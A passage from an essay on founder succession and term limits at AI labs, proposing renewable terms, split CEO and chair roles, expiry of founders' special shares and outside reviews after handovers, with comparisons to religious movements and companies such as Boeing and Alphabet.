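- Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had told Tesla's board whom he would recommend to run the carmaker in an emergency. That does not settle who would run SpaceX or its AI business.
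- At Google DeepMind, Alphabet's chief executive would choose Demis Hassabis's replacement.
- Meta's 2012 warning concerned Zuckerberg's votes, not who would take over his job.

A director at any of these companies can ask to see the emergency plan, and should worry if nobody can produce it within a day.

A founder with a fixed term leaves when it ends unless enough directors vote for another. Directors who want a change then don't have to remove the founder, which would look like an attack. A lab could start with four-year terms, like the Zen Center's, and require a majority of its mission directors to approve each renewal. The vote should be secret and follow a written review of the founder's record on safety. Otherwise it could become a formality, like the Zen Center's later board elections, in which members approved every candidate.

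Boards also waive limits for leaders they want to keep. In 2021 Boeing raised its retirement age from 65 to 70 so that its chief executive, David Calhoun, could stay. A limit offers little protection if the board can easily change it. A lab could require directors to get consent from a separate body, such as Anthropic's trustees, before suspending a limit.

The chief executive should not also chair the board, because the chair decides when succession appears on the agenda. OpenAI already separates the two jobs. Separating them can make matters worse if a founder steps down as chief executive and becomes chair, because the new chief executive then reports to the person whose decisions most need review. The Vatican's two-term wait is a better model. A founder who wants to keep doing research could stay at the lab without managing anyone or sitting on the board.

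Founders' votes need a separate rule because founders can step down and still keep control. When Larry Page and Sergey Brin handed management of Alphabet to Sundar Pichai in 2019, they kept enough votes to control it together. A lab's charter could convert a founder's special shares into ordinary ones a year after the founder leaves. If that would leave the mission exposed to investors, the charter could transfer the special votes to the mission body. Anthropic's founders' share, by contrast, has no fixed expiry date.

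Finally, somebody outside management should review the lab about six months after a handover. New leaders have less reason than the old ones to hide inherited mistakes, though this advantage fades as they make their own. The reviewer should check that the outgoing founder passed on every open complaint and unresolved safety incident. Otherwise new leaders may not learn of them, as happened when some trustees joined Rigpa without hearing about earlier allegations. The reviewer should also ask staff whose approval they actually seek before a major decision, and treat the handover as incomplete if it is still the founder's.

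### Losing an able leader at a dangerous moment

Critics of term limits argue that they remove good leaders along with bad ones. A writer in the Italian edition of the Daily Compass objected to the Vatican's decree, arguing in part that Communion and Liberation had not done badly under its founder, Luigi Giussani, who had no term limit. Leaders of other movements told Instituto Humanitas Unisinos that capable replacements were already hard to find.

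The objection that term limits remove experienced leaders is stronger for an AI lab. If AI becomes dangerous within the next few years, a limit might remove the person who best understands the technology when the hardest decisions have to be made. A founder with a departure date might also rush to release one last model, and investors who disliked a founder could wait for the term to end.

A long limit avoids most of these problems but might come too late to help. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019 and Amodei has led Anthropic since 2021, so a ten-year limit would not affect Altman until 2029 or Amodei until 2031. A much shorter limit would force frequent changes of leader, and each change would cause confusion.

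A dangerous period is also a reason to want checks on a founder, because the founder's mistakes would do the most harm then. There is also some reason to doubt that nobody else could do the job, since young companies often survive a founder's replacement. If a lab really has nobody else who can lead it, it is already at risk, because its founder could fall ill at any time.

Renewable terms are better for most labs than a strict maximum alone. The directors can keep a founder who is doing well, but they have to make that decision and explain it. If a term ends during an emergency, they could extend it once, for no more than six months, with the mission body's consent and a published reason. The founder should not decide whether there is an emergency.
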